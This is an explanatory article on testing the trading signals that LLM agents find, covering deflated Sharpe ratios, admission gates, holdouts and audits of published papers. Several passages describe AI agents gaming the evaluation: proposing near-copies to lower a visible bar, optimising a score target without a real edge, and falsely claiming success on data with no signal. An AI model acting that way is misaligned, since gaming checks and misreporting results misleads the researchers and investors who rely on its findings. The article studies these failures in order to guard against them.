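Gençay's first defence is a floor on the variance, fixed before the search begins. The floor was 0.120 (a standard deviation of 0.35), taken from the low end of the variances in eight earlier searches. Padding still lowers the bar until the variance reaches the floor, and after that each extra trial raises it. In the table, the floor has no effect during the first 30 padding trials.

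The second defence is to keep the bar at its highest value so far, so that padding can't lower it. But this discourages exploration, because once the agent has a candidate above the bar, an unusual idea with an extreme result could raise the bar permanently and disqualify that candidate, while another mediocre variant is safe. A very poor result can also raise the bar. If the 31st trial in the example traded so often that costs pushed its ratio to −5, the bar would jump from 1.04 to 2.14 and stay there for the rest of the search.

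A better floor, as suggested earlier for the DSR, is the variance from sampling error alone, about one divided by the number of years of data. For five years, that gives a standard deviation of 0.45, and the table shows that padding then only raises the threshold. One disastrous candidate can still raise it, but later trials bring it back down.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* goes further and uses one divided by the number of years as the variance itself. It compared several choices of variance in simulated searches where the real winners were known. With the measured spread of related candidates, the score separated real winners from lucky ones no better than a coin toss. The paper's old fixed variance of 1.0 is right only for a one-year backtest. Replacing it with one divided by the number of years raised the share of real winners that passed the DSR from 1% to 41%, and no worthless candidate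 passed.

Gençay also tested the defences on twelve real sequences of trials, adding 30 near-copies with average results after the 30th trial. The plain bar fell by a median of 0.18 and the floored bar by 0.05, while the third bar never fell. After the near-copies were added, a new candidate passed in four of the twelve sequences under the plain bar and in one under each of the other two.

### What 53 searches produced

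Each of the 53 searches in the November study could test up to about 100 candidates, and six added company accounts to the stock data. Gençay fixed the rules before the first run. In 37 searches the system used the live bar to decide what to accept, and in the 16 control searches it simply reported its best strategy.

All 16 control searches reported a strategy. On US stocks, the median held-out Sharpe ratio was −0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.38 with Claude. Of the 37 gated searches, 36 ended with no certifiable discovery. The one certified strategy had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. In all 53 searches, the interval for the selected strategy included zero.

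Gençay takes the single certification as a sign that the gate separates real signals from worthless ones instead of rejecting everything, but luck explains it just as well. With only six to eight independent return streams per search, the best of seven worthless streams would clear a bar of 2.5 spreads about 4% of the time, so we would expect one or two certifications in 37 searches even if no signal were real.

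The held-out intervals are also wide, about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out only large edges. The three controls that used company accounts had a median held-out ratio of 0.77, and the gate certified nothing in the matching runs. The gate may have been right to refuse, but the searches contained no planted real signal, so nobody knows how many real signals it would reject.

### Stopping early

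Gençay also used the bar to end searches. One rule stopped a search once the bar had been at or above the best candidate for three evaluations in a row. It stopped three GPT-4.1 searches after 8 or 9 trials, and they cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80. Their held-out intervals overlapped those of the full searches.

Stopping early saves money when there is nothing to find, but it may end a search that would have succeeded. If exactly one of 100 planned proposals is good and it is equally likely to come at any point, a search that stops after nine trials misses it 91% of the time. Agents may propose their best ideas first, which would lower that figure. Waiting longer helps only a little. When Gençay replayed the recorded searches with a patience of five evaluations instead of three, the median stop came after seven new candidates instead of two.

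A second rule gave each search a budget of 100, subtracted 1 for each trial and added 20 whenever a candidate passed the bar. All three searches ran to the limit of 100 candidates. Gençay concludes that the adaptive budget added nothing, but a budget that starts at 100 and loses at most 1 per trial can't run out before the 100th trial, so the rule couldn't have stopped any search early.

### What changes when the agent sees the bar

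An agent that sees the threshold a signal must pass could learn that near-copies of earlier signals lower it. Gençay varied what the agent saw after each trial and measured the share of candidates whose returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier candidate.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Type of bar | Share of near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | Can fall | 65% |
| Raw results, the bar and the trial count | Can fall | 69% |
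| Only whether a candidate clearly beat the best so far | Can fall | 64% |
| Raw results, the bar and the trial count | Never falls | 64% |

The pattern fits the prediction that showing the bar encourages copying only when the bar can fall. But it is weak evidence that the agent exploited the bar, because the difference is four percentage points with three searches per row, and it shrinks to zero or one point at other correlation cutoffs. Since the agent doesn't need to see the bar to propose good signals, the simplest policy is to hide it.

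*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment in which three commercial agents analysed return data and decided whether anything predicted returns out of sample. In 110 of the data sets, nothing did. The researchers then added a sentence to the task telling the agents to claim success only at the 5% significance level, after allowing for every specification they had tried. False claims fell from 34% to 3% for one agent, 20% to zero for another and 41% to 1% for the third. The agents also found fewer of the real effects that the researchers had planted in 80 other data sets.

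That sentence is cheap and worth adding to any prompt. It can't replace the ledger, because the agent does its own counting.

### Whether a gate carries information or only says no

Any gate that accepts fewer candidates will make fewer mistakes, and so would a coin toss that rejected most of them. Tianlun Zheng's *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* separates the two effects. Each simulated search had 40 candidates, five of them with a planted real edge, and 322 days of training data. An ungated search accepted the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio. The gate accepted it only if

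- at least three of four subperiods were profitable
- the average return stayed positive without the five best days
- the sample was long enough for the size of the edge
- the DSR for 40 trials was at least 0.95

The gate accepted the best candidate that passed, or nothing if none did. A third rule picked the best candidate, whether or not it passed, and accepted it at random at the gate's acceptance rate.

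| Expected t-statistic of the real signals | Worthless share of accepted signals, no gate | Searches in which the gate accepted a signal | Worthless share, gate | Worthless share, random acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% | 100% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% | 20% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The gate helps separate real signals from worthless ones. At a t-statistic of 1.44, it accepted a signal in about 19 of 400 searches, and all of the accepted signals were real. If they had been as error-prone as the ungated winners, the chance of no mistakes would have been about 0.5%. The first row is much weaker evidence because the gate accepted only a handful of signals there, and 40% of them were worthless. The 100% in that row's last column is also due to the small sample. Random acceptance picks from the ungated winners, so its true error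 rate there must be about 59%.

Zheng found the same pattern with market returns from 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds. When the real signals had a t-statistic of about 1.5, the gate cut the share of worthless signals from about 18% to between 0% and 3%, and accepted a signal in about 7% of searches. At a t-statistic of 2.5, the search without the gate was already right 98% of the time, while the gate accepted a signal in only 39% of searches. Zheng therefore concludes that the gate is useful below a t-statistic of about 2.5 and only adds overhead above that.

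The gate accepts so little because a DSR of 0.95 after 40 trials requires a measured t-statistic of about 3.8. The boundary would also rise with the size of the search. An ungated search reliably picks real signals only if they are stronger than the best worthless candidate, whose t-statistic averages about 2.1 with 35 worthless candidates and 3.2 with 1,000. Over five years, a t-statistic of 2.5 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.1, so many of the signals an agent might realistically find are in the range where a gate helps.

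Gates can make weak improvements harder to keep in other fields as well as finance. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments with agents that rewrite their own instructions, a genuine fix was worth about 18 percentage points of accuracy. Keeping every change that raised the score gained the full 18 points, although 17% of the accepted changes were false. The betting test accepted no false changes and gained 14 points. A variant that also tried to control the false discovery rate over the whole run sometimes missed the fix completely.

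### Measuring returns against the market

Zheng's first version of the gate rejected every candidate, including real signals with a t-statistic of 4.0. The strategies held a portfolio that moved with the market, and the gate used their total returns.

The market's daily standard deviation was 2.08%, and the part of each strategy's return that didn't come from the market had a standard deviation of 0.70%. The total standard deviation was therefore about 2.2%, roughly three times the strategy's own risk. A t-statistic of 4.0 measured against the strategy's own risk shrinks to about 1.3 against total risk, so the DSR gate rejected every real signal. After Zheng subtracted the market's return from each strategy's, the gate found a real signal in 98% of searches with signals of that strength.

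When a criterion wrongly rejects every signal, the agent appears to have no good ideas. Zheng recommends planting real and worthless signals and printing each criterion's rejection rate for both groups. A criterion that rejects all the real signals is either broken or too strict for the data.

The error can also favour bad signals. In a rising market, a worthless rule that only buys stocks has a positive Sharpe ratio for the same reason that Gencay's passive benchmarks did. Subtracting the benchmark removes that advantage, but it matters less for signals that buy and sell short equal amounts, because most of the market's movement cancels out.

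### A score that didn't predict later returns

The MinervaScore, from *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, combines five gates into a grade from 0 to 100: the DSR, the PBO, Hansen's test, the minimum track record length and a measure of consistency across market conditions. A strategy earns a seal only if it passes all five.

In simulations, the score ranked a real winner above a lucky one 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the DSR alone, so the other four gates added almost nothing to the ranking. No worthless strategy earned the seal. In searches that contained a real signal, about 20% of winners earned the seal when the search was small and 7% when it had 2,000 trials or more. With 300 trials, the rate was 17% on five years of data and 73% on twenty.

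The researchers then tested the score on real stocks, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. They optimised 352 strategies on data from April 2016 to April 2018 and looked at the next two years of data only once. The rank correlation between the score and the later Sharpe ratio was 0.013 (interval −0.09 to 0.12), and for the DSR alone it was 0.006. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

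None of the 352 strategies received the seal, and their median later Sharpe ratio was −0.15, so refusing them all was reasonable. The result provides little evidence about strategies that pass, but it suggests that a failed strategy's score is uninformative and that a near miss deserves no more money than a clear failure. The researchers also warn against giving the agent the score as a target, because the agent would learn to produce strategies that score well whether or not they have an edge.

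### An order of steps for a loop

1. Before the search, fix the data periods, trading costs, benchmark, list of allowed features, trial budget and gates. The price is that the agent can't find signals outside the list.
2. Run the gates on planted real and worthless signals, using returns in excess of the benchmark. This costs only computing time.
3. Let the agent search, and record every trial. Compute the live bar from the nominal trial count, with the variance from sampling error as a floor, and hide it from the agent. The nominal count makes the bar somewhat too high when many candidates are near-copies.
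4. Stop when the budget runs out, or when the bar has stayed above the best candidate for a long time. Twenty or thirty trials is a safer patience than three, because a good idea may come late.
5. Freeze at most three candidates that clear the bar and test them once on a holdout from after the model's training cutoff.
6. Test the survivors on new returns before committing much money. In the frozen referee of Qu and colleagues, a good signal waited about 500 trading days.

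The strictness of the gate on the search data affects power most. The table assumes 100 independent signals, five years of search data and a five-year holdout. The last two columns give the chance that a real signal among the finalists passes.

| Rule | Chance that a search with only worthless signals accepts one | True ratio of 1.0 | True ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the live bar (1.13) | 43% | 39% | 80% |
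| DSR of 0.95 (1.87) | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |
| Holdout test of three finalists (0.95) | 5% | 54% | 89% |
| Live bar, then holdout | about 1% | 21% | 71% |
| DSR of 0.95, then holdout | under 0.01% | 1% | 18% |

The holdout test already limits the error rate to 5%, so a strict gate ahead of it mostly throws away real signals. The live bar is enough before the holdout, since its purpose is to avoid opening the holdout for a result that luck would easily produce. The search figures are also less reliable than the holdout figures, because the agent revised its signals after seeing the search results.

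If there is no clean holdout, for example because every available year falls before the model's training cutoff, a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.95 is a sensible requirement for any signal that will receive money before it has been tested on new returns. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 fails this requirement four times out of five. Signals that clear only the live bar can still be tested on new data, where a worthless signal takes up a place but loses no money.

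## Judging a published result from an LLM signal search

A paper about a signal search usually gives readers only a Sharpe ratio and a description of the method, not the trial ledger that whoever ran the search can use to correct the result. Six questions help readers judge the ratio. If the paper doesn't answer one, readers can often work out how much the answer could matter.

1. How many trials did the search run, counting failures and earlier runs? If the paper gives no number, multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years. On that scale, the best of 10 worthless signals averages 1.5, the best of 100 averages 2.5, the best of 1,000 averages 3.2 and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9.
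2. How similar were the trials? Near-copies reduce the role of luck, but they also mean that a list of twelve successful signals may contain only a few different ones.
3. Who saw the holdout, and when? If nobody who shaped the signal had seen it, only the number of results computed on the holdout matters.
4. Does the language model's training data cover the holdout years?
5. What costs did the backtest charge? The ratios before and after costs are enough to estimate the fee at which the profit disappears.
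6. What would the paper have reported if nothing had worked? Suppose 25 teams, the number of systems that Qu and colleagues counted, each test a worthless system once on a clean holdout at the 5% level. There is a 72% chance that at least one passes, and that team is the most likely to publish.

### A stock portfolio whose ratio fell from 3.11 to 2.75

The agent in *Beyond Prompting* wrote formulas based on the daily prices and trading volumes of US stocks, and saw results only up to December 2020. The researchers combined twelve of its signals into one portfolio and tested it on 2021 to 2024. Each day, the portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the highest scores and sold short the 10% with the lowest. The first version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 3.11 before costs. The revised version reports 2.75 before costs and 2.21 after.

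The main change is the list of signals. The first list had twelve names but only about six different signals, because four names had the same risk-adjusted returns to three decimal places, as did another three and another two. The researchers described some of these repeats as the same idea from a different run, so the search ran more than once. The revised list has twelve different signals, and several did poorly in the test years, whereas all twelve on the first list had test ratios above 1.3. That makes the lower ratio more believable, because a list frozen in 2020 should contain some signals that fail later.

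The paper gives no trial count. If the researchers kept to their protocol, the thousands of implicit tests behind their t > 3.0 hurdle used only data up to 2020 and don't inflate the result for 2021 to 2024. Any inflation would then depend on how many complete portfolios they compared on the test years. They had at least four, from two lists of signals and two ways to combine them, a linear model and a tree-based one. In their favour, they chose a linear portfolio as their headline result although the tree-based one earned more in the first version of the paper.

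The table shows the DSR for different numbers of portfolios, assuming that returns are normal and independent and that the portfolios are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the portfolios' Sharpe ratios over four years would have a standard deviation of 0.50 from luck alone. The last column uses a trading cost of 5 basis points (0.05%) per dollar traded instead of the paper's 3.

| Portfolios compared on the test years | Best ratio expected from luck | DSR with no costs (ratio 2.75) | DSR at 3 basis points (2.21) | DSR at 5 basis points (1.85) |
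|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.79 | above 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.94 | 0.947 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Largest number with a DSR of 0.95 | | about 8,800 | about 190 | about 27 |

If the researchers compared four portfolios, the result passes easily at all three cost levels. After the paper's own costs, it would fail only if they had compared about 200 on the test years. A small change in costs changes that limit a lot. Three basis points lower the ratio by 0.54, so about 15 would reduce it to zero. In the first version, the portfolio traded more than its value every day. It also gave small and large companies equal weight, and many small companies' shares cost more than 3 basis points to trade. The charge covers commission and the bid-ask spread, but not the fee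 for borrowing shares or the effect of the trades on prices.

The DSR of the finished portfolio can't show whether the test years influenced the choice of signals. If someone picked the best 12 of 100 unrelated, worthless signals and averaged them, the average would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.85 over the years used to pick them. The revised list of signals came out after the first version, which already included results for the test years, so a reader needs to know whether the researchers built the new list from earlier data alone. The system records every round of its search, and a dated copy of that record would settle the question.

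The paper's safeguards against look-ahead don't cover the model's training data, which for a model in use in 2026 probably includes a lot of text about the markets of 2021 to 2024. As for the last question, the high return is the paper's main claim, so a failed test would have left little to publish.

### A cryptocurrency portfolio that works only with equal weights

*From Hypotheses to Factors* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 a similar task in the cryptocurrency market. Two of the researchers also wrote *Beyond Prompting*. The agent proposed signals in a small formula language over five rounds, and signals passed or failed based only on results from 2020 to 2022. The researchers used 2023 for validation and held back the data from 2024 onward. They combined the signals with ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps the weights small, fitted on the training years. On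 the held-back data, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 and returned 44.55% a year after a fee of 5 basis points.

The holdout covers about two years, so the Sharpe ratio of 1.55 gives a t-statistic of about 2.2. A worthless portfolio would do that well about 1.4% of the time, so the result survives a Bonferroni correction for three looks at the holdout but not for four. The paper already reports two looks, one with equal weights and one with weights proportional to market value. The second performed poorly, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the profit comes from small tokens and that the strategy can absorb only a limited amount of money. The result is therefore of little use to a large investor, even if it is real.

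It is less clear whether the holdout data helped choose the signals. In the method section, the agent picks a smaller set of good signals and the researchers then fit the weights on the training years alone. But the results section ranks the signals by their Sharpe ratios on the holdout, lists the best 9 of 25, and describes the portfolio as a combination of the top performers. The ranking does no harm if it is only for display, but if it decided which signals went into the portfolio, the holdout was no longer an independent test. Choosing the best 9 of 25 uncorrelated, worthless signals on two years of data and averaging them would give a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 over those same years, which is more than the paper reports.

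The nine best signals are also similar, combining a few ideas, mainly small size, low trading volume or volatility, a wide daily price range and momentum. Their high ratios may therefore reflect one lucky or unlucky stretch for small tokens. The number of trials is probably above 25, because each round also produced failures. The agent's log includes those failures, so the researchers could easily publish the exact number.

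All the profit came from the short positions, and the fee covers trading but not the cost of holding a short position. The fifth of tokens that the portfolio bought lost about 10% a year, while the fifth that it sold short fell by about 53%. The paper's table of higher fees also doesn't match the headline result. At a fee of 10 basis points, the portfolio's reported turnover implies a ratio of about 1.3, but the table shows 0.57, with an annual return of 1.6% and a tenth of the headline volatility. The table probably describes a different portfolio or uses different units.

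GPT-5.4 is recent enough that its training data could include text about at least part of the test period, so it may have had information about how small tokens performed in 2024 when it chose its formulas.

### Twenty portfolios out of 852

The agents in *VST* produced 852 portfolios of Chinese stocks from the CSI 1000, an index of small and mid-sized companies. *VST* ranked the portfolios by Sharpe ratio in a test period, picked the top 20 and measured them on a separate holdout. The median holdout Sharpe ratio was 0.71 for the top 20 and −0.23 for all 852. Sixteen of the top 20 (80%) made money, compared with 42% of all the portfolios.

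Some of the agents could read test-period results while the search was running, so both selection and adaptive reuse of the test data inflate the test ratios of the 20 selected portfolios, which range from 1.50 to 1.98. The researchers compare these ratios with 1.36, the best ratio expected from luck in 852 trials. With 10,000 trials, that threshold would be 1.62, and some of the 20 portfolios would fall below it.

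The holdout figure of 0.71 is less biased than the researchers suggest. They warn that a DSR correction would discount it because it comes from the top 20 of 852. But no agent saw the holdout and it played no part in the ranking, so the size of the search inflates only the test ratios. The fall from at least 1.50 in the test to 0.71 in the holdout reflects the removal of that inflation.

The evidence that the ranking works is thin. The median holdout ratio was 0.26 for the top 5, 0.48 for the top 10 and 0.71 for the top 20, and the top-ranked portfolio's was 0.25. If the ranking were reliable, the top 5 should have done at least as well as the top 20. The rank correlation between test and holdout ratios over all 852 portfolios was only 0.19. If the 20 portfolios were unrelated, the chance of 16 making money by luck would be about 1 in 1,600. But if they are three groups of near-copies, the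 chance of all three making money by luck is about 7%.

The ratios are also before costs, and the researchers note that spreads, market impact and the Chinese stamp duty on sales can remove much of a ratio of this size. The median single signal among the first 500 returned 5.9% a year on the holdout but trailed the index by 2.8%, so a reader should also ask for the 20 portfolios' returns relative to the index. Those 500 signals had a higher median holdout ratio than the full set of 2,300, about 0.34 against 0.13.

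This paper has the best answer to the last question, because the researchers would probably have reported a failed holdout. Their main claim is that structured messages between agents make a search easier to audit, and they report results that go against their own system. Agents that exchanged ordinary text predicted equally well, and their top 100 signals had a median holdout ratio of 0.86, compared with 0.27 for the structured version. The researchers also report the median for all 852 portfolios, without which the 0.71 would look like the typical result.

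| Question | US stocks | Cryptocurrencies | 852 portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | not given | 25 signals listed, probably more tried | 852 portfolios |
| Similarity | first list had about six different signals | a few ideas recombined | correlated, amount not given |
| Holdout | frozen by protocol, but two versions | unclear whether it affected the selection | unseen by the agents |
| Costs | 3 basis points | 5 basis points | none |
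| Result that weakens the headline | several signals failed | fails when weighted by market value | median of all portfolios is −0.23 |

### An audit of 91 papers

Zhang's audit measured how often papers answer such questions. Before reading any paper for the audit, Zhang fixed the list of 91 papers, ten things to record about each, five hypotheses and the analysis script. The 91 papers, 50 of which describe trading agents, came from a collection of 233 on LLM trading and related topics. Language models recorded the answers and had to support each with a quotation, which a script checked against the paper's text. A second model repeated the work on 18 papers without seeing the first answers. Its answers matched the first set on costs every time, and on trial counts and leakage 89% of the time.

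The table covers the 75 papers that had a trading test.

| What the paper reports | Share of 75 papers |
|---|---|
| No trading costs | 51% |
| A flat cost rate | 40% |
| Costs estimated from data | 9% |
| Nothing about leakage from training | 40% |
| Leakage acknowledged but not controlled | 32% |
| A test after the training cutoff, a live test or a model with dated training data | 28% |
| No trial count | 60% |
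| A trial count without a correction | 31% |
| A result corrected for multiple testing | 9% |

The share of papers with a trial count overstates how many disclosed the size of their search. Of the 23 papers that gave only a count, 13 counted repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds, which measures how much the result varies, not how many strategies the researchers tried. That leaves 17 of the 75 papers, or 23%, that disclosed the size of the search or corrected for it. Only five papers combined trading costs, a control for leakage and a trial count, and one of those five released its code.

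The median test lasted 12 months, and a quarter of the tests lasted six months or less. Among the 13 papers that gave a Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. If someone tested about 25 worthless signals over 12 months, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 on average.

Two of Zhang's five hypotheses held up. Test periods were short, and most papers that needed a control for leakage did not have one. A third, that fewer than 10% of papers would report a trial count, was too pessimistic. Thirteen papers were too few to properly test the other two, that high ratios would go with short tests and with missing costs. The two papers that ignored costs had a median ratio of 3.46, against 1.62 for the 11 that included them, but the p-value was 0.10.

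So the audit doesn't answer readers' main question, whether weak reporting leads to higher Sharpe ratios. It also can't show that any strategy fails. The coding may also be wrong, because a quotation proves that the text exists but not that the model interpreted it correctly. Zhang builds and sells research tools in this field, and released the data so that others can check the counts.

### What researchers can answer

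A reader who asks for a deflated ratio may be asking for the wrong thing, and the researchers may have good replies.

The best answer to concerns about data snooping is a result on a clean holdout, which needs no deflation however large the search was. The reader should then check how long the holdout is and what data the model was trained on.

Researchers may also argue that economic reasoning reduces the need for a correction. *Beyond Prompting* requires the agent to give a reason for each formula and describes its selection rules as a practical substitute for the DSR. Good reasons would help by raising the share of tested signals that are real. In the example used earlier, raising that share from 2% to 10% would cut the share of worthless signals among those that pass t > 3.0 from 18% to about 4%. But a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any formula, so its reasons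 need a test of their own. In the search by Liu and colleagues, the agent's first signals were significant somewhat more often than simple signals made without a language model, but the gap was small enough to be luck.

Trading a combination of signals answers the concern about a single lucky signal only on a clean holdout, where the combination counts as one test. On the data used to pick the signals, combining them makes data-snooping bias worse, as the composites of worthless signals showed.

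A restricted formula language limits how closely an agent can fit the data. It also lets researchers check a result by generating random formulas in the same language, putting them through the same selection rules and combination, and reporting the resulting ratios. If random formulas often reach 1.5 on the holdout, a ratio of 1.55 means little. This check needs no assumption about correlation, but it has to use as many candidates as the agent did.

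### What a report should contain

Zhang proposes that a report include at least six lines, covering the test period, the model and its cutoff, costs, the number of configurations tried, a corrected statistic and a benchmark. The list below adds how similar the trials were, how the holdout had been used before, and what the researchers planned to do if the test failed.

- the dates of the test, the number of assets and how the portfolio weights them
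- the language model, its training cutoff and whether the test came later
- the number of trials, including failed candidates and earlier runs, with repeated random seeds counted separately
- the return series of all trials, or at least their correlations and the spread of their Sharpe ratios
- every result computed on the holdout, with the date and who or what saw it
- the DSR or a resampling test that uses the full trial count, for any result on data the search has used
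- the Sharpe ratio before and after costs, and the cost at which the profit disappears
- the return relative to a benchmark with similar market exposure
- a dated plan, written before the test, of what the researchers would report if it failed
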